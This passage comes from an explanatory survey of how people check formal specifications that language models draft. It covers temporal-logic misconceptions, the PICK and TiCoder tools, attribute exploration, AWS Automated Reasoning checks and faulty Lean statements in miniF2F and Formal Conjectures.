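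The other error is to think that "x U y" (x until y) requires x to stop when y begins. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, trace this error to ordinary English, where "until" sometimes implies a stop. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" allows the robot to stay docked afterwards, but "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. The formal U doesn't require x to stop, so "motor on U at destination" allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives.

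A further mistake concerns what a formula permits more than what its symbols mean. Asked to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", four researchers in the 2022 study produced, in effect:

```
F( Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)) )
```

This means that at some moment the light is on and from the next moment it stays off. A light that goes on, off, on and then off for good satisfies the formula at the second "on", although it has been on twice. The writers were presumably thinking of the first time the light comes on, but F can refer to any moment. A correct version is "¬Red U (Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))", which requires the light to be off until the one moment it is on.

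The mistake recurred in Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They surveyed students and researchers, including people at a specialist symposium on temporal logic. About ten of the symposium group saw this question, and four made this mistake. The survey also separated three skills:

| Group | Wrong when judging one history | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
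|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students with LTL training | 2–3% | 16% | 21–25% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The questions differed between groups, so the rows are not directly comparable. But within every group, people made the fewest errors when deciding whether a given history satisfied a formula, and the most when writing a formula.

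In the capture-the-flag game, people showed a mild form of the bias even when judging single histories. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these judgements from the 2022 study. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every round, except that in one round they did not for histories that broke the formula.

### Reading a rule and foreseeing its consequences

These results support the premise that recognising a rule is easier than writing one, as long as "recognising" means putting a formula into words. But a model's formula can match the wording of the requirement and still be wrong, because the requirement itself allows something that nobody wants.

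In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) built a system that helps with mismatches between a requirement's wording and its formula. A model drafts an STL formula from a person's requirement, and another step translates the formula back into English. This step does not see the original requirement, so it cannot hide the draft's errors by correcting them in the translation. The person accepts the result or explains what is wrong.

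In one example, a projector blind had to remain closed for the next five minutes. The model used F ("at some point") instead of G ("always"), and the translation read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The error is obvious to anyone who knows what the blind is for. After a correction in plain English, the model replaced F with G.

The system processed forty requirements with each of seven models. With the four strongest models, people accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions, usually without corrections. This is encouraging about the process, but as in the AnIML trial, the acceptance rate does not show whether people detect wrong formulas. In a separate check, experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas, but software, not people, had accepted them, so the check does not measure how many wrong formulas people let through.

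Back-translation would not have helped with the faulty capture-the-flag rule. The rule translates accurately into English as "blue avoids red, visits the flag and is at home at some point." A person who wanted blue to win could compare every phrase with that aim and still approve the rule. They would notice the error only if they imagined blue standing at the flag for the rest of the game, which the rule allows. This may be why the English format did not improve accuracy in Siu and colleagues' experiment, although it removed the need to read symbols.

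Nobody had to write rules in their experiment, so it doesn't show that judging rules is harder than writing them. Someone writing a rule must foresee the same losing plans as someone judging it and also master the notation, so writing may well be harder. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants specified how objects should be arranged and then tended to disagree that their specification captured what they had intended. But judging can be easier than writing and still be too hard to do reliably. An organisation that replaces a specialist's writing with a domain expert's approval needs the expert to be good at review, which the comparison with writing does not establish.

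Domain experts have an advantage over the participants, most of whom had only just learned the game. A nurse knows that patients sometimes wait for hours in accident and emergency, and may think of those waits when reading a rule that begins at admission. But the game was tiny, its rules were explicit and the opponents never moved. In hospitals and on roads, a rule can go wrong in far more ways than anyone can list on a screen.

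The participants also had to imagine the plans without help. Siu and colleagues propose showing example plans beside each rule, or asking people to pick the valid rule from several instead of judging whether a single rule is valid. They also suggest studying how auditors and lawyers learn to find cases that break rules, since formal-methods courses offer little practice in this.

Some tools already show people what a formula allows. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes one that helps people with no training in logic understand how a game-playing program behaves. Users choose a start, an end and a condition in between from menus. The tool turns these choices into a temporal logic formula and plays matching clips of the program. The menus came after pilot studies in which people's free-text requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too ambiguous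 to formalise. Prasad and colleagues go further by letting people with almost no knowledge of LTL choose between candidate formulas by judging only example histories.

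## Choosing between candidate formulas by judging examples

To approve a temporal logic rule, a reviewer has to imagine the histories it allows. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that gives the reviewer concrete cases to judge. PICK gets several candidate formulas from a language model and computes cases that some candidates allow and others forbid. The reviewer decides which cases should be allowed, without having to read a formula, and these decisions eliminate candidates until one or none is left.

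### How PICK narrows the choice

Suppose that a model has drafted two versions of the hospital rule:

```
A:  G( admit → (¬review U (clot ∧ bleed)) )
B:  G( admit → F(clot ∧ bleed) )
```

Version A requires both assessments before any consultant review, while version B only requires them at some point. Every history that satisfies A also satisfies B, but some satisfy only B, such as one where the patient arrives on Monday, sees the consultant on Tuesday and has the assessments on Wednesday. A clinician can judge that history without knowing what the operator U means, and their judgment counts against B if they reject it or against A if they accept it.

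If L(A) is the set of cases that A allows and ¬L(B) is the set that B forbids, the cases that A allows and B forbids are

```
L(A) ∩ ¬L(B)
```

PICK draws its examples from this set and from the reverse one, L(B) ∩ ¬L(A). The method therefore works only if the formal language has certain properties:

| Property | Why PICK needs it |
|---|---|
| Closure under negation | the language can also describe the cases that a candidate forbids |
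| Closure under intersection | the language can describe the cases that one candidate allows and another forbids |
| Decidable equality | software can always determine whether two candidates allow the same cases, and merge them if they do |
| Easy sampling | software can quickly produce concrete cases from such a set |

The cases must also be small enough for a person to judge without looking anything up. LTL and regular expressions (patterns that describe strings of text) have these properties. Access policies do too, provided the software considers only a limited number of users and resources.

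PICK shows cases in pairs because research on learning suggests that people notice differences more easily side by side. When the user accepts a case, every candidate that allows it gets an upvote and every candidate that forbids it gets a downvote. When the user rejects a case, every candidate that allows it gets a downvote, but the others get no upvote, so a candidate can't win merely by forbidding cases the user rejects. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the winner needs at least one upvote. Users can also answer "unsure", which leaves the votes unchanged.

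In one run, the user wanted a regular expression for Unix file paths, and PICK had four candidates:

| Case | User | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accepts | up | down | down | up |
| `../a/` | accepts | down | up | down (out) | up |
| `/a` | accepts | up | down (out) | down | up |
| `//` | rejects | down (out) | | | |

R4 wins with three upvotes and no downvotes after the user judges four short strings. R3 still receives votes after its elimination because users can change earlier answers, and a change may bring a candidate back.

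Most Unix systems accept `//` as another way to write the top-level directory, so R4 matches this user's idea of a file path, which is stricter than the rule those systems apply. PICK can be used to identify the user's idea but not to check whether it is correct.

### The cost of misjudging a case

Each time a user misjudges a case, the right candidate gets one downvote, whether the mistake was to accept or to reject. The right candidate therefore survives if the user makes no more than one mistake. If the user judges each of n cases correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of survival is

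```
pⁿ + n × pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p)
```

For 14 cases, a typical number for one of the LTL problems below, this gives:

| Chance of judging each case correctly | Right candidate survives if one downvote eliminates it | Right candidate survives if two downvotes eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 58% |
| 95% | 49% | 85% |
| 99% | 87% | 99% |

Prasad and colleagues began with a limit of one downvote and raised it to two after many people in early trials eliminated every candidate. The table shows why the limit matters, and that users can often lose the right formula even if each case is easy. Asking more questions separates the candidates better but gives users more chances to make a second mistake.

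Real mistakes are not independent. A user who misunderstands the requirement may misjudge two similar cases for the same reason, and then tolerating a single mistake doesn't help.

### Regular expressions

In the first experiment, 150 crowd workers with programming experience looked for regular expressions that matched written descriptions. A third chose from a bare list of four candidates and could also answer that none was right. The others used PICK, with or without the list visible.

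| Problem | Bare list | PICK with the list | PICK without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

PICK helped greatly on the word and date problems. On the time problem, only the version that hid the list did significantly better than the bare list (p = 0.024), and on the variable-name problem neither version did. The versions with and without the list did not differ significantly on any problem.

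In the word problem, the words consist of the letters a and b and have at least two letters. The right pattern and its most popular rival were:

```
Right:  ((a|b)b)+(a|b)?
Rival:  ((a|b)b)+
```

Here "a|b" means a or b, "+" means one or more repetitions, and "?" makes the last letter optional. The rival lacks that optional letter, so it matches only words of even length and wrongly rejects "aba". Of the 50 people with a bare list, 19 chose it. Even among the 13 people in this group who regularly used regular expressions, none solved both the word problem and the date problem.

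In the date problem, 19 people who were given only a list chose a pattern that mixes up the long and short months, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. Few people would make that mistake if they were judging individual dates.

But the date results probably overstate how well PICK works. Since no candidate was right, the experiment counted eliminating all four as the correct answer. Careless or inconsistent answers can also eliminate all four. A candidate needed four upvotes to win in these experiments, so someone who clicked at random would usually eliminate everything. Most participants were clearly not clicking at random, because they did well on problems where one candidate was right, but some of the 66% to 70% may have succeeded by accident.

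The candidates for variable names suggest why PICK helped so little there. The description allows letters, digits and underscores, as long as the first character isn't a digit. One wrong candidate differs from the right one only on names made entirely of underscores, such as `_` and `__`. To separate the two, PICK has to show such names, which follow the description but look odd. Anyone who rejects two of them eliminates the right pattern. Software can find the cases on which two candidates differ, but people may find those cases the hardest to judge.

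### Access policies

An access policy determines who may do what with a resource. One policy in the second experiment covered a gradebook, in which teachers, students and teaching assistants can view or grade assignments. A case is a single request. For example, a teaching assistant who is also a student might ask to grade a submitted assignment. People reading a policy easily forget that one person can have two roles.

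| Policy | Bare list | PICK with the list | PICK without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Each condition again had 50 people. PICK was clearly better than the bare list only for the accounting policy (p = 0.016 for the version with the list and 0.005 for the version without it). For the gradebook, the version with the list was barely significantly better than the bare list (p = 0.043), which is weak evidence because the researchers made nine comparisons. Neither version was significantly better for servers and firewalls. But PICK users scored higher in all six comparisons with the bare list, so a modest general benefit is likely.

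These accuracy figures combine two different failures. A user who settles on a wrong policy may put it into use, while a user who eliminates every candidate knows that something has gone wrong. In each PICK condition, two to four times as many people eliminated every candidate as with the bare list. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test its significance, but they see the higher rate as an advantage because a missing policy is safer than a subtly wrong one.

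That is reasonable for a firewall, but each of these problems had a right answer, so anyone who rejected every candidate had wrongly rejected the right one. They would then have to reword their request and try again. PICK keeps their earlier judgments and applies them to the new candidates, which saves effort if the judgments were right. If one was wrong, it will count against the right candidate again unless the user notices and corrects it.

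In this experiment, a language model wrote one policy for each of the three problems. The researchers checked these drafts, found them correct and used them as the right answers, then altered them to make the wrong candidates. Someone who accepted the model's original drafts without reading them would have scored 100%, while PICK users scored 60% to 70%.

The researchers chose simple policies because a longer list would have overwhelmed the people working without PICK. Models will make more mistakes on an organisation's real policies. But without PICK, a busy administrator would usually accept the first draft rather than study a list of four, and the experiments do not compare PICK with accepting the first draft. As in the OE-Assist study, adding a person helps only if the model is wrong often enough to outweigh the person's own mistakes.

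### Temporal logic without reading formulas

The third experiment used formulas that people trained in LTL had written for requirements about coloured lights in two earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues. Prasad and colleagues took three of these requirements and used the formulas written for them, both right and wrong, as candidates. Fifty crowd workers then judged histories of the lights without seeing any formulas.

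They reached the correct formula in 84 of 150 answers (56.0%). The trained people had written a correct one 43.3% of the time in one study and 44.0% in the other.

Most of this advantage came from one requirement, that the red light is on in exactly one state. A history in which the light comes on twice exposes the trained people's common mistake, and a PICK user can judge that history by counting. On the other two requirements, the crowd workers did not differ significantly from either trained group. For one of these, that whenever red is on, blue is on then or later, the data could not rule out that the crowd workers did more than ten percentage points worse.

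The comparison is also uneven, because the trained people had to write a formula, whereas the crowd workers chose from a set that always contained a correct one. A random choice would have been right about 20% of the time on average. The experiment shows that people can often find the right formula without reading any, but not that judging histories works better than reading the candidates. Testing that would have required another group that chose from a list of formulas.

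In practice, the right formula may be missing from the candidates, as it sometimes was even after five attempts in Newcomb and Ochoa's test. This experiment did not test whether people would reject every candidate in that case.

The amount of work seems acceptable. Participants who found the right formula typically judged 8, 14 or 16 histories, depending on the requirement. The researchers did not analyse how long participants took, because crowd workers may do other things during the task. The experiments therefore do not show whether PICK saves time.

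The participants also differed from the domain experts a hospital would have. All reported programming experience, and those working on policies and LTL also reported familiarity with basic logic. They judged cases against a description someone else had written, whereas a clinician judging the hospital rule would know its purpose, which should make many cases easier. But clinicians may also discover that they disagree about a case or had never considered it, and the experiments did not test how well PICK handles that.

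### Mistakes that all candidates share

PICK looks for disagreement between candidates, so it has no targeted way to expose a mistake that all of them share. For example, no version of the hospital rule covers people still waiting in accident and emergency, and a history built from admissions, reviews and assessments cannot show that somebody is waiting.

When only one candidate remains and still needs upvotes, PICK shows cases that it allows and cases that it forbids. This may help the user notice a mistake that all the candidates shared, but PICK does not target cases where a mistake is likely. Users can add their own cases if they think of any. Teams can also vary the candidates by using several models or by altering formulas to reflect known misconceptions, such as leaving out "always".

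Prasad and colleagues argue that better language models will make PICK more useful, because many requests are ambiguous however good the model is. A pattern for "countries of North America" has to include or exclude the Caribbean, and only the user can decide which. The argument is good as long as the candidates reflect the different readings. But if better models all produce the same reading, PICK will merge their candidates and the user may never get to choose between readings.

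Some common languages do not meet PICK's requirements. No algorithm can determine, for every pair of SQL queries, whether one returns everything the other does. SQL cases are also harder to judge, because a query's result makes sense only alongside the database it came from. A system called APEL avoids the first problem by comparing queries on one fixed database, but its users still struggled to judge results that involved a lot of calculation.

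*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes a related tool, FOUNDRY, which uses the accepted and rejected cases while a model is still drafting. The model proposes both software designs and example scenarios, and the user classifies the scenarios. A checker rejects any design that conflicts with these classifications or with a stated invariant, and the model tries again. The checker examines behaviour only up to a fixed size, and FOUNDRY stops after a set number of attempts.

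### Tests as examples for program code

General-purpose programming languages do not meet PICK's requirements either, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of Python programs whether they behave identically. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, therefore rely on tests that a model writes. Their tool, TiCoder, has a model draft many programs and many tests for the same request. Each test consists of an input and an expected result. TiCoder runs every program on every test and gives each test a score:

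```
score = smaller group / larger group
```

TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it splits the programs into those that pass and those that fail. The score is 1 if half of the programs pass, and either answer from the user will then discard half of them. It is 0 if every program passes, because the test cannot separate them. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether its expected result is right.

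Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, illustrates the use of examples with a request for the elements that two lists share. One test can establish whether the result should contain repeats. Most programmers who had to read an assertion for the same task missed a mistake about repeats.

In the user study, 15 programmers each worked on three short problems. For each problem, they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions.

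| | No tests | Judge two tests | Supply the results of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was significant (p = 0.001). Both versions with tests significantly reduced participants' reported workload, but the differences in time were not significant. The 84% and 64% do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 15, so they may be statistical estimates rather than counts. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but most were PhD students.

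The study's conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that would remove one or two of the wrong programs, so participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four suggestions left to examine. A real user might get less useful tests. TiCoder also has no equivalent of PICK's second downvote, so a single wrong answer discards every correct program.

People who are shown an expected result may approve it even if it is wrong. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the result 0 correctly approved it, but when participants had to supply the result themselves, half answered 0 and half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved the test if it had wrongly shown 3.

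In another problem, however, both tests showed wrong results, and everyone who judged them noticed. One test required the program to accept "Hello_world", although the description allowed only lowercase letters. People reject some wrong results, especially obvious ones, but an example that comes with an answer can mislead them, as a drafted formula can. PICK avoids this problem by showing a case without suggesting an answer.

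Early systems often proposed tests with wrong expected results. According to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test that TiCoder showed matched the intended behaviour for 61% of problems in one benchmark and 73% in another. Current models should do better.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on these benchmarks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one benchmark, GPT-4's top suggestion was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit. A single well-chosen example can provide most of the benefit, which is encouraging because each further question gives the user another chance to discard the right program.

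### Asking until no question is left

PICK and TiCoder help people choose among candidates but do not ensure that the candidates cover everything that matters. Attribute exploration, which the mathematician Bernhard Ganter developed in the 1980s, does guarantee this for one simple kind of constraint. An algorithm, not a language model, proposes constraints of the form "everything with these properties also has those properties", and the expert confirms each one or gives a counterexample.

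Baader and Sertkaya (2009), in *Usability Issues in Description Logic Knowledge Base Completion*, use countries as an example. With three of their properties (coastal, Mediterranean and member of the EU), the questions could go like this:

| Question | Expert's answer |
|---|---|
| Is every country coastal, Mediterranean and in the EU? | No, Switzerland is none of these |
| Is every EU member coastal and Mediterranean? | No, Austria is neither |
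| Is every Mediterranean country coastal and in the EU? | No, Turkey is not in the EU |
| Is every Mediterranean country coastal? | Yes |
| Is every coastal country Mediterranean? | No, Germany is not |

No questions remain after five answers. The fourth answer already implies that every Mediterranean EU member is coastal, and Germany is a counterexample to the claim that every coastal EU member is Mediterranean.

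Baader, Ganter and colleagues (2007) adapted the method to ontologies in *Completing Description Logic Knowledge Bases using Formal Concept Analysis* and proved that the questions always end. When they do, every true constraint of this form follows from the ones the expert has confirmed, and every false one has a recorded counterexample. Coverage is therefore complete, but only for constraints of this form between the chosen properties.

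The method has considerable limits. Its guarantee covers only the properties that somebody listed, so a hospital that forgot to list "waiting in accident and emergency" would still have a gap. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing, as in the rule about consultant reviews. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of properties.

The proof also assumes that the expert answers every question correctly. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) notes that this requires an expert on every property and every possible object, and calls the requirement impractical. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) describes a version in which experts can answer "unknown". The result is then complete only relative to what the experts know.

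Baader and Sertkaya tried an early version of their tool with biologists, using an ontology of human protein phosphatases, a family of enzymes. They called the trial promising but found that the biologists sometimes answered incorrectly. The biologists also wanted to postpone difficult questions, which might each require a literature search or a new experiment. Baader and Sertkaya changed the tool so that experts could postpone questions and correct mistakes without starting again.

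A wrong "yes" is more dangerous than a wrong "no", because a "no" requires a counterexample that somebody else can check, while a "yes" requires only that the expert can't think of one. For example, an expert who forgets Turkey might confirm that every Mediterranean country is in the EU. The algorithm will then treat this as settled and skip every question whose answer follows from it. The expert will discover the mistake only if they later enter a country that contradicts it or notice a strange conclusion.

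It can also be hard to trace a strange conclusion back to the wrong answers that led to it. Sertkaya proved in *Explaining User Errors in Description Logic Knowledge Base Completion* that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Attribute exploration thus depends on experts finding counterexamples on their own. The programmers who judged assertions rarely did this unless they already suspected a problem. A language model could suggest a possible counterexample with each question. The expert would then judge a concrete example, as in PICK, instead of thinking of one.

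## Testing constraints after approval: company policies and mathematical statements

Software can search for strange conclusions by working out what an accepted constraint implies in particular cases, so experts don't have to wait until they happen to notice one. Amazon does this with company policies, and Google DeepMind does it with mathematical conjectures.

### A leave policy as logical rules

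Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models first extract variables from the policy document, such as an employee's months of service, and rules that connect them. Some variables take their values from a fixed list, such as types of leave, and the models extract these lists too. One example rule grants parental leave:

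```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The operator comes first in this notation, and "=>" means "if … then". A full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible.

When an employee asks about leave, several models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into the policy's variables. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold together, then compares the answer with the rules. If the policy contained only the rule above, the results would be:

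| Employee | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| full-time, 18 months | eligible | valid |
| full-time, 18 months | not eligible | invalid |
| full-time, 3 months | eligible | satisfiable |
| full-time, 3 months | not eligible | satisfiable |

"Satisfiable" means that the rules neither prove the answer nor contradict it. This rule grants leave to some employees but doesn't deny it to anyone, so the service cannot reject a chatbot's promise of leave to someone who started three months ago. Newcomb and Ochoa's formula for the manual override had the same flaw.

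### What the expert sees

After the extraction, the expert can read the rules in formal notation or in English. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the service builds the English version from fixed "if … then" templates, so that no language model can distort it. The documentation, including AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, warns of several errors to look for:

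| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Two variables for one thing, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService` | models translate the same question in different ways |
| A conclusion without a condition, such as `eligibleForParentalLeave` alone | everyone is eligible, and an ineligible employee is "impossible" |
| Two rules that contradict each other | the result is "impossible" for every question that involves both |
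| A pick-one list for things that can coexist, such as veteran and teacher | nobody can be both |
| A missing rule or variable | the service cannot check answers that depend on it |

An automatic quality report flags unused variables and conflicting rules. A fidelity report splits the document into numbered statements and links each one to the rules it supports. It also scores the policy from 0 to 1 on how much of the document it covers and how accurately the rules match the document. AWS intends the fidelity report for experts who can't read formal logic.

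A statement with no linked rule may indicate a gap. If someone formalised the hospital guideline this way, the passage about patients who have waited 12 hours in accident and emergency would appear as a row with no rule beside it. This helps more with coverage than the tools for choosing between candidates do, but it cannot reveal a rule that the document's writers forgot.

An and colleagues extracted 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. Reviewing the rules at one minute each would take more than 24 hours. An and colleagues write that manual inspection gives strong guarantees if people review every rule carefully, but they admit that this is hard when many complex rules interact. The claim of strong guarantees seems optimistic even for short policies, because programmers who judged model-written assertions one at a time accepted about half of the incorrect ones.

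### Scenarios and test questions

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* therefore recommends testing, starting with scenarios that software generates from the rules. Each scenario is a situation that a single policy allows, unlike PICK's cases, which separate competing candidates. The service shows first the scenarios most likely to be wrong. The expert gives a thumbs up if the situation should be possible, and otherwise a thumbs down with an explanation.

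In AWS's example, the scenario is a full-time employee with three months' service who is eligible for parental leave, although the policy requires 12. An expert can reject this without reading any logic. The service then proposes a change to the rules, which could be to add the reverse condition:

```
(=> eligibleForParentalLeave (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))
```

Now only full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can be eligible, and the last two results in the first table become "invalid" and "valid".

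The repair also makes another possible error worse. AWS's advice on writing clear policies gives the example of leave for full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service, but the rule requires *more than* 12. If a company's document used the "at least" wording, a full-time employee with exactly 12 months would be eligible. The service would have labelled that answer "satisfiable" under the original rule, but with the reverse condition added, it would reject the correct answer as "invalid". An expert who tested only three months and 18 months would not notice the error.

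Scenarios also can't show a real situation that the rules have made impossible. An and colleagues found one in Ryanair's refund policy. The document begins with a broad statement that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel, and lists exceptions later. The models turned the statement and one of the exceptions into separate rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
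- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

Under two of the rules, a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated would be both entitled and not entitled to a refund. No generated scenario will contain such a passenger, because no situation involving one can satisfy both rules. A test question about denied boarding exposed the conflict when the service returned "impossible" and listed the two rules.

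An expert who writes a test question, a possible answer and the expected result can test only the cases they think of. The service can also write the questions, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced, but it draws them from the same document as the rules. If a model misreads a passage in the same way when writing the rule and the test, the test will pass despite the error.

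A question can also involve something the policy has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". It will probably also list the fake note as something it could not translate, but a reader who checks only the result will miss that warning.

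### A repair that passed all the tests

Since June 2026, the service has also been able to repair a policy automatically, by searching for changes that make failed tests pass. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* demonstrates this with another leave policy. The chatbot has told a part-time employee with eight months' service that they qualify for parental leave. The test expects "invalid", but the service returns "valid" because of a rule that grants leave to anyone with at least six months' service. The automatic repair makes two changes:

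| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| Deleted | if service is at least 6 months, the employee is eligible |
| Added | if the employee is part-time, the employee is not eligible |

All four of the policy's tests now pass, and the walkthrough tells the user to accept the changes. But the repair deleted the rule that granted leave. The walkthrough mentions no other rule that grants it to full-time employees, and without one the policy no longer makes anyone eligible. For a full-time employee with ten years' service, both "eligible" and "not eligible" would then be merely satisfiable. A fifth test, with a full-time employee who should qualify, would show whether the policy still works. A better repair would have kept the six-month rule and restricted it to full-time employees.

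AWS emphasises in its guide that nothing changes until a person approves it, but also tells that person to trust the test results over the list of changed rules. Someone who follows this advice would approve the repair at once. AWS warns that a repair can pass the tests and still make a rule less faithful to the document, and recommends comparing the fidelity report's accuracy score before and after the repair. This comparison is sensible, but reading the deleted rule would be a more direct check.

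### What "99% accuracy" measures

When the service launched, AWS advertised its accuracy in the title of *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS later explained that the 99% figure is the share of correct results when the translation of the question and answer is unambiguous. The figure measures how well the service checks answers against the rules, so a company could get the same accuracy with rules that misstate its policy.

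An and colleagues ran a more demanding test with 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. Models extracted the rules, and nobody reviewed them. The expected results came from the documents, so wrong rules could lower the score. Over three runs, or 1,689 decisions, the service wrongly approved ten answers. The paper reports this as 99.4% "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals.

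The service approved only 179 answers, however, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It approved only 15% of the correct answers. A service that never approved anything would have 100% soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards caution. They argue that a company with a busy chatbot wants to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval, and that it can revise unapproved answers or pass them to staff. The measure is reasonable for running a chatbot, but the test can't distinguish wrong rules from mistranslated questions, so it gives no error rate for the rules.

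The evidence on human review comes from the Ryanair policy. People spent several hours correcting its rules, and An and colleagues compared the two versions on 62 test items:

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Other answers wrongly approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |

Review clearly helped the service approve more correct answers, but the evidence that it prevents wrong approvals is weaker. If the corrected policy still let through one wrong answer in ten, it would have a 15% chance (0.9¹⁸) of rejecting all 18 wrong answers in this test. The reviewers had also run some of the test items while making their corrections, and had held back only about a third of the items.

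Some of the experts' work could not be tested. The airline's policy offered a refund for delays of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim it. Software can show that the text allows both readings, but the airline has to choose one.

AWS does not seem to have published how many wrong rules reviewers catch or how closely the fidelity scores match experts' judgements. In the Ryanair study, a reviewed policy worked better, but the number of errors that remained in it is unknown.

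### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians have a similar problem when they write a theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean's checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

miniF2F is a collection of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, each written in both English and Lean. Researchers had used it for about four years to compare automated provers when Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two versions of every problem. More than half of the problems had discrepancies, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. They then measured how the corrections affected five provers. The best of these was Goedel-V2:

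| Fault in the Lean statement | Problems | Proved before correction | Proved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 88 | 75 | 68 |
| Greatly simplified | 81 | 73 | 55 |
| Impossible to prove | 16 | 0 | 9 |

Most of these faults had remained uncorrected through four years of use because neither kind is visible in a table of scores. A prover gets full credit for proving a statement that is too easy, and it looks weak when it fails on an impossible one. Researchers can find impossible statements by also asking provers to prove the negation, and easy ones by reading what the provers have proved.

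Ospanov and colleagues also found that language models were unreliable judges of new translations into Lean. A model approved 97% of one system's translations, while human experts approved 66%. Part of the gap may come from the procedure. The system could make up to 128 attempts at each problem. The experts checked only the first attempt that Lean accepted, but the model may have been able to reject many before approving one. With a single attempt per problem, the model usually approved a smaller share than the experts did. These were older models, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's approval alone when a system can keep trying until it gets one.

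### Provers that search for faulty statements

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's repository of the same name, which contains 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof and other systems then regularly try to prove and refute the statements. When people inspect the successful attempts, they mostly find faults in the statements.

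Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far. In 252 of these (87%), the source was accurate and the person or model that formalised it made a mistake. Another 23 resulted from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source.

One mistake was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The first version required

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
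```

In words, for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in the polynomial f is odd. This looks like an exact translation. Take f = 1 + x + 3x², whose coefficients are all odd:

| Power of x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in Lean | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Lean defines a coefficient for every power of x and sets it to zero for powers that don't appear in the polynomial. Zero is even, so no polynomial, including f, can meet the condition. The corrected version checks only the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

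Under the faulty definition, no polynomial has odd coefficients, so any conjecture about every such polynomial is true, and any conjecture that one exists with some further property is false. A prover could settle either kind in a few lines, and such a short answer to an open problem would make a mathematician suspicious. Trying to prove in Lean that 1 + x has odd coefficients would also have exposed the mistake. The repository now includes 2,144 test statements, many of them written to catch such mistakes.

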